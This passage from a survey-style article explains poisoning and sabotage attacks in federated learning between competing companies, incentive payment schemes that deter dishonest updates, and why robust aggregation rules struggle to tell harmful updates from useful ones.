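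The victims fared worse than in SelfishAttack. With 20 attackers, honest parties' accuracy, averaged over the aggregation rules, often fell below that of their local models. In those cases, a release rule would at least have given them back their local models, but the attackers would still have kept the better model. With 10 attackers the damage was much smaller, and more of the attacked models would presumably have passed the release rule.

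Most of these experiments used false updates, but Zhang and Ye also tested attackers who only changed the labels of their training records. Pair flipping changes every label to the next class. Symmetric flipping spreads the wrong labels across the classes. The table shows the results when 20 of the 50 participants were attackers and the updates were combined with Bulyan, a robust aggregation rule. Fashion-MNIST consists of small pictures of clothes.

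| Dataset | Joint model, no attack | Symmetric flipping: joint model | Symmetric flipping: attackers | Pair flipping: joint model | Pair flipping: attackers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 98.6% | 97.3% | 98.1% | 51.5% | 98.1% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 85.6% | 81.4% | 84.4% | 41.8% | 83.7% |
| CIFAR-10 | 59.4% | 39.8% | 49.7% | 26.1% | 49.4% |

The attackers ended up with the better model every time, which is not surprising, since they still had the true labels. But the large leads again depend on a joint model that the victims would probably refuse. Each party had about 1,200 of the MNIST digits, and a model trained on those alone should score far above the joint model's 51.5%. Symmetric flipping on MNIST left a joint model that most victims would probably accept, but the attackers' lead was only 0.8 points.

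### Choosing the size of the loss in advance

FedThief's attackers have little control over how much accuracy the joint model loses, and they often make it too inaccurate for victims to still want it. Other researchers have designed attacks that aim for a particular accuracy.

Zhang, Yao and colleagues (2023), in *Denial-of-Service or Fine-Grained Control*, imagine a company that plants malicious participants in the federated learning of a competing service. The company has its own model elsewhere, so it doesn't need to repair the one it damages. It wants to make the competitor's model slightly worse without anyone noticing. Zhang and colleagues say the attack would be hard even to detect, because the server has no access to the parties' data or to the accuracy that honest training would have reached.

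The FMPA attack has three steps in each round. First, the attacker predicts the next joint model by extrapolating from earlier ones, which every party receives. It then adjusts the predicted model until its accuracy on the attacker's own records falls to a chosen level. Finally, it calculates the update that would make the server produce the adjusted model. This calculation is exact if the server averages the updates and the attacker's prediction is right. With other aggregation rules, it is approximate.

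Zhang and colleagues tested this on CIFAR-10 with 20% malicious parties. They aimed for accuracy losses of 2.5%, 5% and 10% against each of nine aggregation rules. In 22 of the 27 combinations, the actual loss was within 1% of the intended one. The largest difference was 3.3%, against a rule designed to detect outlying updates.

Pan, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Performance Guaranteed Poisoning Attacks in Federated Learning*, found FMPA less precise when only 10% of the parties were malicious. When updates were combined by averaging and the attack aimed for 60% accuracy on CIFAR-10, it lowered the joint model's accuracy to 53.2%. It had almost no effect against some robust aggregation rules.

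The FedSA attack borrows a method from control engineering, where a controller repeatedly measures how far a machine is from its intended state and corrects it. The attacker first makes a deliberately mediocre model as a target, for example by stopping training early. In each round, the attacker measures the difference between the target and the current joint model and sends an update that reduces it. Because the attacker responds to how the joint model has changed, the attack depends less on accurate prediction. The attacker can also choose how fast the joint model approaches the target, and can change the target during training.

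FedSA came closer to its targets when five of the 50 parties were malicious. On CIFAR-10, where honest training reached 64% to 67% accuracy depending on the aggregation rule, FedSA missed targets of 60%, 55% and 50% by an average of 1.3, 1.4 and 0.8 points. Pan and colleagues prove that the joint model converges to the target, but the proof assumes that the combined model responds smoothly to changes in the attacker's update. Rules that discard some updates altogether don't meet this assumption, so the evidence for them is experimental.

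This kind of control is a serious problem for a release rule. An attacker who can bring the joint model's accuracy within a point or two of a target can take away most of a victim's gain from joining and leave just enough for the victim to accept the model. In one of FedSA's tests with the mean, honest training reached 66.6% accuracy, the attackers aimed for 55%, and the joint model ended at 56.4%. A victim whose local model was 50% accurate would accept the attacked model for its gain of 6.4 points, unaware that honest training would have added another 10.2.

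The attacker would need to know roughly how accurate its rivals' local models are. If the parties have similar amounts of similar data, the accuracy of its own local model is a good estimate. If their data differ, no single target accuracy for the joint model works against every rival. A target just above the strongest rival's local model leaves the weaker rivals with a large gain, while a lower target leads the strongest rival to use its local model instead. Neither group of researchers tested its attack against a release rule, so it is still unknown how close an attacker could get to its target in practice.

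FMPA and FedSA damage everyone's copy of the joint model equally. A participant that also wanted to use the model would have to combine such an attack with something like FedThief. That seems possible, since FedThief works with different ways of producing false updates, but the attacker would probably gain little, because mild attacks produced small leads in Zhang and Ye's experiments.

### What an attacker can do with records alone

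SelfishAttack, FMPA and FedSA all rely on false updates. An attacker that must run the agreed training code, on a pooled server or inside secure hardware, can choose only which records it contributes. It is much less clear whether such an attacker could control the joint model as closely.

*An Equivalence Between Data Poisoning and Byzantine Gradient Attacks* (Farhadkhani, Guerraoui and colleagues, 2022) considers a form of federated learning in which each party trains a personal model and a penalty keeps these models close to a shared one, which is also trained. The paper proves that, for some simple models, if an attacker can steer the shared model to a target by sending false updates that settle down over time, it can also get as close to that target as it likes by training honestly on false data. The reverse is also true.

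The proof requires the training loss to be convex, which means roughly that it has a single valley. Linear and logistic regression meet this condition. The proof also requires that a party with enough consistent data ends up with the personal model that matches those data, whatever the other parties do.

The attacker can replace the false updates with false data in two steps. The updates converge to a fixed update, and some fixed personal model would produce almost the same one, so the attacker could report that model in every round and have the same effect. It can then generate many inputs and label them with that model's answers. Honest training on those records recovers the false personal model, and the shared model ends up where the false updates would have taken it.

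The target can be any model the attacker could reach with false updates, including one slightly better than the victims could train alone. Farhadkhani and colleagues show that a single attacker can reach any target if the penalty is the squared distance between the models. They recommend the plain distance as a simple protection because it limits each party's influence on the shared model.

The theorem sets no limit on how many false records the attacker may need, and the number depends on what the other parties supply. If ten banks each upload 2,000 records, one of them can't keep adding false records until the attack succeeds. The result shows that limiting participants to supplying data offers no protection in principle, but it doesn't show that an attacker of ordinary size could hit a chosen accuracy.

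Farhadkhani and colleagues also use the equivalence to show a limit on any defence against false data. Suppose *F* of *N* parties are malicious and the honest parties would each prefer a different model. No method can guarantee that the shared model's distance from the average of the honest parties' preferred models will be less than *F*/(*N* − *F*) times the largest distance between any two of those models. That factor is 0.11 for one attacker in ten and 0.43 for six in twenty. An attacker therefore has more room when the honest parties differ more. The limit applies to the distance between parameters, which may or may not make much difference to accuracy.

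Neural networks don't have convex losses, so the theorem applies to them only if all the layers except the last are fixed and the attacker can construct inputs that produce particular values inside the network.

In *Inverting Gradient Attacks Makes Powerful Data Poisoning*, Bouaziz, El-Mhamdi and Usunier (2024) started with a harmful update and searched for images and labels that would produce a similar one under honest training. The method comes from privacy research, where attackers use it to reconstruct people's data from their updates. On CIFAR-10, false records making up as little as 1% of the training data reduced neural networks to the accuracy of random guessing. The attack was generally weaker than sending the harmful updates directly, because a CIFAR-10 image has only 3,072 adjustable values and a network has far more parameters.

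This attacker wanted to make the model useless, and a release rule would easily stop the attack. But the result shows that false records can imitate false updates quite closely, even in neural networks. They could probably imitate milder updates too, such as those of FedSA, but Bouaziz and colleagues did not test this.

Their attacker also knows the model's current parameters and creates new false records at every training step, which many real attackers could not do. A party in federated learning receives the joint model each round and could do something similar if it is free to change its data. On a pooled server, a party uploads its records once, before training begins, and sees no intermediate models. It could still falsify some labels and keep the true ones for itself, but it would have to guess in advance how many to falsify so that the joint model is only slightly better than its rivals'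 own models.

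## A game between competitors: why sabotage pays and how payments can stop it

SelfishAttack and FedThief assume that some parties have already decided to do damage. Dorner, Pashaliev and colleagues (2023), in *Incentivizing Honesty among Competitors in Collaborative Learning and Optimization*, ask when an ordinary competitor would choose to do damage and what would dissuade it. They treat joint training as a game in which every party wants a good model for itself and bad ones for its rivals, as in SelfishAttack. They look for a Nash equilibrium, a set of strategies from which no party can gain by changing only its own.

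Most of the analysis concerns a simple learning task, estimating an average. Each of *N* parties holds the same number of records and wants to know the overall mean of some quantity, such as the loss on a type of loan. Each sends the average of its own records to a server, which averages the reports and returns the result.

### What a party wants and what it can do

A party's error is the expected squared distance between its final estimate and the true mean. Its reward is

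(average error of the other parties) − *s* × (its own error).

The weight *s* measures how much the party cares about its own estimate. At *s* = 1, its own error matters as much to it as its rivals' average error. As *s* approaches 0, it cares almost only about making its rivals' estimates worse.

To attack, a party adds random noise, a fixed shift or both to the average it reports. It can choose the noise and shift after looking at its own records, but it can't use outside knowledge of the true mean to set the shift. Hiding some of its records has the same effect as adding noise, because an average of fewer records is less reliable.

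In this one-round game, the attacker remembers what it added, so it subtracts its own contribution to the error from the joint estimate and gets the same estimate as if it had been honest. SelfishAttack's attackers, by contrast, had to keep learning from models they had damaged.

To defend itself, a party mixes the joint estimate with its local one, giving the local one a weight *β* between 0 and 1. Let *E* be the error of a local estimate and *V* the total variance of the noise that the other parties add. A party that trusts the joint estimate completely (*β* = 0) has an error of

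*E*/*N* + *V*/*N*².

With mixing, the error becomes

(1 − *β*)² × (*E*/*N* + *V*/*N*²) + *β*² × *E* + 2*β*(1 − *β*) × *E*/*N*.

Fixed shifts have the same effect as noise, except that *V* then also includes the squared size of their sum.

### Ten similar parties

Suppose ten parties each have a local error of 1. If all are honest, the joint error is 0.1. If one adds noise of variance *v*, the joint error for the other nine is 0.1 + *v*/100.

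The nine victims do better with this joint estimate than alone until *v* reaches 90. If they expelled the attacker and averaged their own nine reports, their error would be 1/9, or about 0.111, so they would be better off without the attacker once *v* passes about 1.1. A victim that compares the joint estimate only with its local one tolerates 81 times as much noise as one that compares it with the nine-report average. For *N* parties the ratio is (*N* − 1)².

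A party can reach the lower threshold just by hiding records. If all records come from the same distribution, a party that averages only one in *k* of its records adds noise of variance *k* − 1. It passes 1.1 by hiding slightly more than half of its records, although everything it reports is genuine. The server still gives its report the same weight as the others, which is now too much. To reach 90, the party would have to use only one record in 91.

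Mixing changes the picture for large amounts of noise. The best weight for the local estimate in this example is *v*/(90 + *v*).

| Noise variance *v* | Victim's error without mixing | Best weight on the local estimate | Victim's error with the best mix |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.10 | 0% | 0.10 |
| 1.1 | 0.11 | 1% | 0.11 |
| 10 | 0.20 | 10% | 0.19 |
| 90 | 1.00 | 50% | 0.55 |
| 900 | 9.10 | 91% | 0.92 |

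With the best mix, a victim always does at least slightly better than it would alone, however much noise the attacker adds. The release rule would never reject such an estimate. But a victim can choose the best mix only if it knows how much noise the others have added, and mixing hardly helps when they have added only a little.

### Why no amount of lying is stable

Whatever finite amount of noise the others add, a party's best *β* is below 1, so it still gives the joint estimate some weight. Each rival can therefore raise that party's error by adding more noise, without harming itself. This means no finite amount of noise is a best choice, and Dorner and colleagues prove that the game has no Nash equilibrium in which every party's manipulation is finite. In the limit, at least one party distorts its report without bound and nobody gains anything from the joint estimate.

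Real parties can't send absurd numbers without being noticed. If the noise variance is capped and nobody uses fixed shifts, then in equilibrium every party adds as much noise as the cap allows. With ten parties and a cap of 1, equal to the variance of an honest report, everyone's error is 0.18. That is almost twice the 0.10 they would get if all were honest, but still far better than working alone. With a cap of 9, the error is 0.53. A strict plausibility check can therefore preserve much of the gain from joining, even if every party lies as much as it can.

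### Making lies cost money

In Dorner and colleagues' first remedy, the server charges each party *C* times the squared distance between that party's report and the average report, then divides each charge equally among the other parties. The server needs only the reports, and it keeps no money.

In the example, an attacker who adds noise of variance *v* raises each rival's error by *v*/100. Its own squared distance from the average rises by 81*v*/100, because its report also pulls the average a little towards itself. The other parties' distances rise too, and the attacker gets back *C* × *v*/100 from their charges. Its net payment is therefore 80*C* × *v*/100. Lying doesn't pay if this exceeds *v*/100, so *C* must be greater than 1/80, or 0.0125. With *N* parties the condition is

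*C* > 1/((*N* − 1)² − 1).

At *C* = 0.02, adding noise of variance 10 would gain the attacker 0.10 but cost it 0.16. Everyone being honest is then a Nash equilibrium, and each honest party's expected net payment is zero. Dishonest equilibria also exist, but if every party's *s* is at least 1, none gives the parties a higher total reward than honesty.

The parties must also want to join. Dorner and colleagues prove that joining is worthwhile if the others are honest, there are at least three parties and *s* is greater than *N*/(*N* − 1)², which is 0.12 for ten parties. In the example, the true threshold is lower, at about 0.012, so a party would stay out only if it hardly cared about its own estimate. Joining cuts its own error from 1 to 0.1 and its rivals' error from 0.111 to 0.1.

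With two parties the scheme fails completely. Both reports are always equally far from their average, so the two charges cancel.

Collusion is a more serious weakness. Dorner and colleagues don't prove that the scheme resists it, though they expect it to withstand small coalitions. Whether it does depends on how far *C* is above the minimum. Suppose several of the ten parties add the same shift to their reports and tell one another, so that each can correct for it. By the same arithmetic, *C* must be above 0.067 to deter two such parties and 0.225 to deter three. Five colluders pay nothing on balance, and six profit, because they move the average so far that the honest parties become the outliers.

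### Noisier answers and a corrected theorem

Payments work only if the parties value money and accuracy on a common scale. The second remedy avoids money by having the server add noise to the estimate it returns to each party. The variance of the noise is *C* times the squared distance between that party's report and the average, so a party that lies receives a worse estimate.

Honesty by everyone can then be an equilibrium if *s* > 1/(*N* − 1)² and

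*C* > 1/(*s*(*N* − 1)² − 1).

For ten parties with *s* = 1, *C* must again exceed 0.0125. At *s* = 0.5, *C* must exceed 0.025, because a party that cares less about its own estimate needs a stronger deterrent.

Honest reports also differ from the average by chance, so honest parties receive noisy answers too. In the example, their error at the minimum *C* is 0.111, the same as if one of the ten had not taken part. Unlike the payments, this loss does not cancel out.

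An earlier version of the theorem omitted a necessary condition. Dorner and colleagues discovered this when they used a language model to try to formalise their results in Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs. The missing case is a party that ignores the server's answer and uses only its local estimate (*β* = 1). A noisy answer can't hurt such a party. It can send unlimited noise and ruin the others' estimates while its own error stays at 1. The corrected theorem requires every party to keep its weight on its local estimate below

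1 − 1/√(*Cs*(*N* − 1)²(1 + *C*)).

Noisier answers therefore deter a party only if it wants to improve its own estimate at least a little. Zhang, Yao and colleagues imagined a competitor that has its own model elsewhere and plants participants in a rival's training. It doesn't want to improve its estimate, so noisier answers wouldn't deter it. Payments could, because they cost it money whether or not it uses the joint estimate.

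Dorner and colleagues note that raising *C* can bring the limit on *β* arbitrarily close to 1. This protection increases honest parties' errors, as in the ten-party example with *s* = 1.

| *C* | Highest weight on the local estimate that the theorem allows | Honest party's error |
|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 22% | 0.12 |
| 0.1 | 66% | 0.18 |
| 1 | 92% | 0.55 |
| 10 | 99% | 0.92 |

To deter a party that needs almost nothing from the joint estimate, the server has to make that estimate almost worthless to everyone.

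Chen, Zhu and Kandasamy (2023), in *Mechanism Design for Collaborative Normal Mean Estimation*, use a similar penalty to discourage parties from inventing data. Each record costs money to collect, so a party might collect a few and invent the rest, even with no wish to harm the others. The server returns some of the other parties' data unchanged and adds noise to the rest in proportion to how much the party's submission differs from the unchanged data. Collecting enough data and reporting it truthfully is then an equilibrium, and the total of errors and collection costs is at most twice the lowest possible total. For ten parties, the lowest possible total is 32% of what they would incur separately, and the mechanism guarantees at most 63%.

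Such guarantees usually hold only if the other parties are honest too. In *Collaborative Mean Estimation Among Heterogeneous Strategic Agents*, Clinton, Chen and colleagues (2024) study parties with different data collection costs. They prove that no nontrivial scheme in this setting can make truthful reporting a party's best choice whatever the others do, and none can ensure that a party gains from joining whatever they do.

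### From averages to trained models

For training over many rounds, Dorner and colleagues prove a weaker result. By charging for distance in every round, the server can keep each party's noise below any level it chooses, though not at zero. The proof assumes that the loss is strongly convex (shaped roughly like a bowl) and that parties add only random noise, in amounts they fix in advance.

The researchers tested the payments on two neural networks, which don't meet the first assumption. One learned to recognise handwritten characters from FeMNIST, with each of 3,597 writers as a party, and the other learned to classify the sentiment of tweets. In each of 10,650 steps, three randomly chosen parties sent updates. A third of all parties added noise, and the researchers measured how their reward changed with the amount of noise. This reward was the final model's loss minus the payments, so these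 parties gained nothing from a good model.

Without payments, more noise brought a higher reward. On FeMNIST, a noise level of 9 raised the loss by 0.042, and a penalty rate of 0.00005 was enough to make adding that much noise unprofitable. At four times that rate, 90% of the writers still paid less than 0.006 on balance when everyone was honest. On the tweets, a noise level of 5 already raised the loss by 0.079, so deterrence required higher penalties. At the highest rate tested, one honest party in ten paid more than 0.034.

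Combining updates by their median instead of their mean didn't remove the incentive to sabotage. The median reduced the effect of a given amount of noise, but parties could do as much damage as before by adding more. Payments based on distance from the median still made adding noise unprofitable.

A later paper by other researchers, *Gradient Manipulation in Distributed Stochastic Gradient Descent with Strategic Agents* (2026), addresses the gain that remains from lying over many rounds. It proposes payments that add up to zero and don't require a central server. Under these payments, the incentive to lie shrinks to zero as training continues, whereas in some earlier schemes for federated learning the total gain from lying grows without limit. The paper's guarantees on how fast training converges are again for convex losses.

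### Would a penalty on distance stop a small contamination?

A payment scheme can work without identifying the attacker, as long as it makes lying cost more, on average, than it brings in. But the calculation above assumes that the attacker values all errors equally, which is not true of an attacker targeting a particular group.

Suppose ten banks each report default rates for 50 groups of customers, in units that make the local error 1 for each group. One bank raises its figure for a single group by 3. The joint figure for that group rises by 0.3, and its error rises from 0.10 to 0.19. The bank's squared distance from the average rises from about 45 to about 52, and this increase of about 7 is smaller than the ordinary variation between honest banks.

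At *C* = 0.02, the bank pays an extra 0.144 on average to cause damage of 0.09. Lying therefore benefits the bank only if it values errors in this group more than 1.6 times as much as errors elsewhere. A lender that wants its rivals to reject one group of applicants may well value errors in that group much more than that.

The form of the penalty also matters. If the attacker's gain is proportional to how far the figure moves, and its penalty to the square of that distance, a small enough lie is always profitable. A higher *C* makes the most profitable lie smaller, but never zero.

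Distance is an even less reliable sign of harm when an attacker trains a neural network normally on a few hundred false records. Dorner and colleagues tested only random noise, so we don't know how their payments would affect such an attacker.

The server could instead judge each update by its performance. In *A Bayesian Incentive Mechanism for Poison-Resilient Federated Learning*, Commey, Sarpong and colleagues (2025) propose that the server pay a party a fixed reward and include its model in the average only if the model's loss on a private validation set is below a threshold. With 100 parties, half of whom changed every label to the next class, the joint model reached 96.7% accuracy on the MNIST digits, compared with 43.5% under plain averaging.

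This guarantee covers only attacks that clearly raise the loss on the validation set. That set had 200 records in these tests, so a targeted group that made up 2% of it would have only four members. The threshold of 2.5 was very lenient, because a model that gives all ten classes equal probability scores 2.3 with the usual cross-entropy loss and would earn the reward. The scheme caught the label changers because their models gave high probability to wrong classes. Commey and colleagues also count only payments and costs in a party's reward, so their proof doesn't apply to a competitor who profits from the damage.

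### Honest parties that pay for being different

As with adversarial training, an honest party can suffer for having unusual data. At *C* = 0.02, a bank whose true figure for one group is 3 higher than the others' would pay 0.144 on average, and the other nine would receive 0.016 each. That bank might also gain less from the joint estimate than the others do, because the average describes its customers poorly.

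Dorner and colleagues acknowledge this problem. The expected payment is zero only because, in their model, all parties draw their data from the same source and none can predict whether it will be an outlier. A real company can often predict this and may then stay away, although its unusual data could be especially useful to the others. Dorner and colleagues recommend keeping *C* as low as possible and applying the scheme only to companies, not to individuals. However, a low *C* leaves little margin against collusion or targeted lies.

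*Incentivizing Truthful Collaboration in Heterogeneous Federated Learning* (2024) addresses parties whose data differ. It proposes payments that add up to zero and make sending truthful updates nearly the best choice for each party when the others are truthful. The payments removed the incentive to manipulate updates in all three of its test tasks. The guarantee that training converges again requires a strongly convex loss.

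### Should competitors share at all?

Honest sharing can also hurt a company by improving its rivals' products. In *Strategic Data Sharing between Competitors*, Tsoy and Konstantinov (2023) study two companies that use their models to cut production costs. Each will share all its data only if it expects sharing to raise its profits. If their products compete, a company gains from sharing only if its rival holds a large enough part of their combined data.

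How large a share of the data the rival must hold depends on the market. Suppose the companies' products have a similarity of 0.8, where 1 means identical, and the avoidable cost halves whenever the data double. By Tsoy and Konstantinov's formula, the rival must hold at least 39% of the data if the companies compete by choosing how much to produce, or 43% if they compete on price. At a similarity of 0.2, the threshold is about 24% in both cases. The threshold is also lower for harder learning tasks, because extra records remain useful for longer. In simulations with three and four companies, groups that shared data were also larger when products differed more or the task was harder.

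If the companies can share part of their data, the smaller one gives everything and the larger one bargains. With a similarity of 0.8, a company whose rival has 80% as much data as it does gives up about 85% of its own. If the rival has half as much, it gives 16%, and if the rival has a tenth as much, it gives about 0.1%. (These figures are approximate and assume that the models affect only a small part of costs.)

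*Defection-Free Collaboration between Competitors in a Learning System* (Werner, Karimireddy and Jordan, 2024) considers two companies that sell predictions to the same customers. At equal prices, every customer would choose the better model. If the companies share fully, their models become identical, and they undercut each other until both earn nothing. The table applies the paper's revenue formulas to illustrative model qualities on a scale from 0 to 1.

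| Arrangement | Stronger company's quality | Weaker company's quality | Stronger company's revenue | Weaker company's revenue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No sharing | 0.90 | 0.60 | 0.108 | 0.018 |
| Only the weaker shares | 0.95 | 0.60 | 0.123 | 0.019 |
| Only the stronger shares | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.041 | 0.009 |
| Both share everything | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0 | 0 |

Both companies earn the most when the stronger one learns from the weaker one and gives nothing back. A saboteur who spoils its rival's model and keeps a good one for itself aims for the same outcome. Because the difference in quality reduces price competition, even the victim would earn more in this market than under honest sharing, but customers would be worse off.

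Werner and colleagues propose a compromise in which the weaker company always shares, and the stronger one shares as much as it can without reducing either company's revenue. In a test on MNIST, both companies earned more revenue than when only the weaker one shared. The scheme gives neither company a reason to leave, but it assumes both exchange information honestly.

This result comes from price competition, but some companies compete mainly on quality. Colin-Mourre, Garrido-Lucero and Loiseau (2026), in *Pareto-Optimal and Strategyproof Data-Sharing Between Competitors*, study companies whose profit is their market share multiplied by the probability that a visiting customer buys. In their model, there is always a way to share data that benefits every company. They recommend a contract in which the company with the most data receives all the other companies' records, and the others receive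 just enough data to keep the ratios between the companies' accuracies unchanged.

Suppose two companies have 6,000 and 4,000 records, and a model trained on *n* records makes a sale with probability *n*/(*n* + 1,000). The larger company receives all 4,000 of the smaller company's records and gives it 1,600 in return. Both models improve by 6%. If the companies have no other competitors, their market shares stay the same and both profits rise by 6%.

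Colin-Mourre and colleagues estimated profit gains of 8% to 68% on hotel bookings from Expedia. The gains were largest when the task was hard and several companies had similar amounts of data. They also proved that no company can profit by hiding records if each additional record improves accuracy less than the one before. The Expedia data didn't quite meet this condition, but one company acting alone could gain at most 0.04% by hiding records, and two doing so at once could gain at most 1.4%.

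The contract removes the reason for one of the attacks in Dorner and colleagues' game without payments or added noise. But it works by counting records, and a company that falsifies some labels still submits the full number. Nguyen and colleagues instead reward quality, by transferring money to companies whose models have a lower loss on their own data. In their simulations, larger transfers led companies to generate more data for joint training and raised total welfare. But a low loss on a company's own data is weak evidence that the labels are true, since a model can fit consistently false labels well.

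## Why those who gain most from joining can check least

Payments can discourage sabotage without anyone identifying it. Most defences in federated learning instead inspect each update and reject or weaken the ones that look harmful. Raynal and Troncoso (2024), in *On the Conflict between Robustness and Learning in Collaborative Machine Learning*, argue that to recognise harmful updates reliably, a party must already know so much about the task that it hardly needs the others.

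### Two ways to judge an update

An ideal check would find the largest error the model could make on any input after adopting the update. Nobody can compute this, because it would require every possible input and its correct answer. Robust aggregation rules compute a substitute score instead and accept an update if the score is below a threshold *δ*. Raynal and Troncoso sort most published rules into two families.

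Distance rules measure how far an update *θ* is from a reference update *θ\**:

score = Δ(*θ*, *θ\**),

where Δ is any measure of distance. The reference can be the party's own update, something calculated from everyone's updates, or zero, in which case the rule simply limits the size of an update. Multi-Krum, for example, assumes that at most *f* of *n* parties are malicious. For each update, the server adds up the distances to the *n* − *f* − 2 updates nearest to it. It then averages the *n* − *f* updates with the lowest totals. With ten parties and *f* = 2, each total covers six distances and the server keeps eight updates.

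Behaviour rules test what the model does:

score = π(*θ*; *D*) − π(*θ\**; *D*),

where π is a measure such as the error rate and *D* is the whole range of data the model is meant for. In error-rate rejection, the server or party builds two models for each update, one with the update and one without it. If the model is wrong 12.0% of the time with the update and 11.5% without it, the score is 0.5 points. The rule rejects the *f* updates with the highest scores, even if everyone is honest.

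### Telling harmless updates from harmful ones

Raynal and Troncoso describe the inspector's task as a game. A challenger shows the inspector one update, which is either harmless or harmful, and the inspector must say which. The inspector can use its own data and any other information it has, such as the updates a server has received from everyone else.

They also define a learning game, in which a party must train a model whose loss is within *ε* of the best possible. They call a party's gain from honest pooling its learning potential, and in their experiments they measure it as a difference in accuracy.

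### Why distance rules leave room for manipulation

A party can't know in advance what a useful update from someone else will look like. If it sets a tight limit on how far an update can move the model, it rejects updates that contain anything new. Loosening the limit enough to accept those updates also lets in harmful ones of the same size, because the limit doesn't restrict the direction in which the model moves.

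Training takes many rounds, so an attacker can also split a large change into small ones. If the threshold limits each step to 0.5, the attacker needs at least 20 rounds to move the model a distance of 10. With a threshold of 5, two rounds could be enough, although averaging with honest updates slows the attack in both cases. Lowering the threshold delays the attacker but also slows honest learning.

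Raynal and Troncoso's theorem on distance rules states that a party can win the learning game for every *ε* if it can choose the reference, distance and threshold so well that it never misjudges an update. Such a party has nothing to gain from joining. In the proof sketch, the party searches all the updates within the threshold, keeps those its test accepts and builds a model from them. The search might take impossibly long, but the theorem sets no limit on computing time.

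The theorem is weaker than it sounds. It covers only perfect judgement, so it doesn't establish how much a party must know to be right 99% of the time. The proof sketch also treats harmless updates as useful, although an update that changes nothing is harmless but useless. It also assumes the party can use only its own knowledge, whereas Multi-Krum compares each update with those from other parties. The simpler argument, that a limit on size can't separate honest updates from harmful ones of the same size, doesn't depend on the theorem.

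The experiments support the simpler argument. Twenty parties, two of them malicious, learned to recognise the MNIST digits over 50 rounds. The attackers sent updates designed to cancel everyone else's and set all the model's parameters to zero. Raynal and Troncoso tested three rules against this attack: a limit on the size of updates, Multi-Krum, and self-centred clipping, which shortens any update further than *δ* from the party's own. When the parties had different data, they learned nothing under any of the rules, and under Multi-Krum the attackers eventually took over the model. Parties with similar data did learn, but their models still drifted towards the attackers' target.

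The researchers then varied the threshold for self-centred clipping.

| Threshold *δ* | Honest parties without an attack | Parties' models under attack |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | Learned nothing in 50 rounds | Moved very slowly towards the target |
| 1 | Improved, but not to their best level | Moved part of the way |
| 5 | Learned quickly | Almost reached the target by round 50 |

Calculating the threshold from the spread of the updates made matters worse. The attackers almost tripled the threshold by sending updates that increased the spread.

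In another test, ten parties, each with 39 to 80 medical records, jointly trained a model to predict diabetes, and two of them were malicious. Under all three rules, the error rate settled at 32%, as good as the best result in the earlier study whose set-up the researchers copied. But the models predicted "no diabetes" for every patient, and were right 68% of the time only because most patients in the test set didn't have it. Under the release rule, a clinic with the same mix of patients would have received this useless model if its local model was wrong more than 32% of the time. A local model trained on 39 records could easily be that bad.

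Raynal and Troncoso also trained a model to steer cars from photographs of the road, with one malicious car among eleven. Under Multi-Krum and the size limit, the model always steered straight ahead. Its typical error was 0.25, compared with 0.107 in the original study, though some of that difference may come from training for only a tenth as long.

### Why behaviour rules need data that the party lacks

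For behaviour rules, Raynal and Troncoso define a harmful update as one whose score would exceed *δ* on the whole range of data. A party can calculate the score only on its own records, so its judgement depends on how well those records represent the rest.

Their proof sketch relies on a standard result in learning theory. A party's data are *ε*-representative if every possible model's average loss on them is within *ε* of its true loss. A party with such data can estimate the effect of any update to within 2*ε*. It can also learn well alone by choosing the model with the lowest loss on its own data:

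1. The chosen model's true loss is at most *ε* above its loss on the party's data.
2. Its loss on the party's data is no higher than that of the best possible model.
3. The best model's loss on the party's data is at most *ε* above its true loss.

The chosen model is therefore within 2*ε* of the best. Raynal and Troncoso conclude from this that a party's success at judging updates is proportional to its success at learning alone.

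But the sketch doesn't establish proportionality. It shows that very representative data are enough for both tasks, while judging an update can take much less. *ε*-representative data must give the right answer for every possible model at once, whereas checking a given model only requires estimating one number. A hundred records that the attacker hasn't seen are rarely enough to train a good model, but they usually give a model's accuracy to within about ten points, however complicated the model is.

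The argument is much stronger for two kinds of harm. One is harm to cases that the party's records don't include, which testing on those records can't reveal. The other is harm too small for the party to measure. Suppose an update causes new errors on 1.5% of records and corrects old errors on 0.5%, so accuracy falls by one point. In a test on 100 records, the party would see one or two new errors and perhaps one correction. It would need about 800 records for the loss to be twice its standard error. An attacker that keeps the joint model useful can limit itself to these two kinds of harm.

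Raynal and Troncoso tested two behaviour rules, error-rate rejection and RD-SVM, on MNIST with ten honest parties. RD-SVM rejects an update if its loss on the party's test data is higher than that of the party's current model. The researchers counted an update as harmful if its score on the full dataset was too high. A party with a random 10% of the training data wrongly accepted 31.5% of the harmful updates under RD-SVM and 36.9% under error-rate rejection. A party that had seen only two of the ten digits did worse. Its reported figure is one half, but it is unclear whether this means half of the harmful updates or half of the accepted ones. As a party's data grew, it judged updates better but its learning potential shrank. The results were similar when a server did the checking.

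Since nobody was attacking, the harmful updates came from honest parties and happened to raise the error, perhaps only slightly. The figures suggest that these rules are poor at borderline cases, which are the kind a careful attacker would produce, but they don't show that a third of serious attacks would get through. A party with 10% of MNIST has about 6,000 digits, enough to train a fairly good model, so even a party with little left to gain made many mistakes.

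In the published version, Raynal and Troncoso (2025) call both families unsuitable for medicine and self-driving cars, where errors can cause physical harm. They did not analyse rules that combine distance with behaviour, but expect them to have the same problem.

### A weak local model is an easy bar

The release rule is a behaviour rule that accepts any joint model with a lower error rate than the party's local model. A party with little data is at a double disadvantage, because its local model is easy to beat and its test is imprecise.

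The table shows three imaginary hospitals that would all receive a 90% accurate model from honest joint training.

| | Small clinic | Medium hospital | Large hospital |
|---|---|---|---|
| Validation records | 20 | 200 | 2,000 |
| Accuracy of the local model | 60% | 75% | 88% |
| Loss the release rule allows | Just under 30 points | Just under 15 | Just under 2 |
| Standard error when testing a 90% accurate model | 6.7 points | 2.1 | 0.7 |

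If an attacker lowers the joint model's accuracy to 80%, when honest training should give 90%, the clinic and the medium hospital will normally accept it and lose ten points of accuracy each. The large hospital will normally keep its local model. The clinic would struggle to notice the loss even if it knew the 90% figure, because a model with 90% accuracy still gets four or more of 20 records wrong about 13% of the time.

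Error-rate rejection is a stricter test, since it compares the joint model with one that leaves out the suspect's update. But a clinic with 20 records could hardly measure that difference. Both models also start from the current joint model, so the comparison misses any damage from earlier rounds.

### Trusted records held by the server

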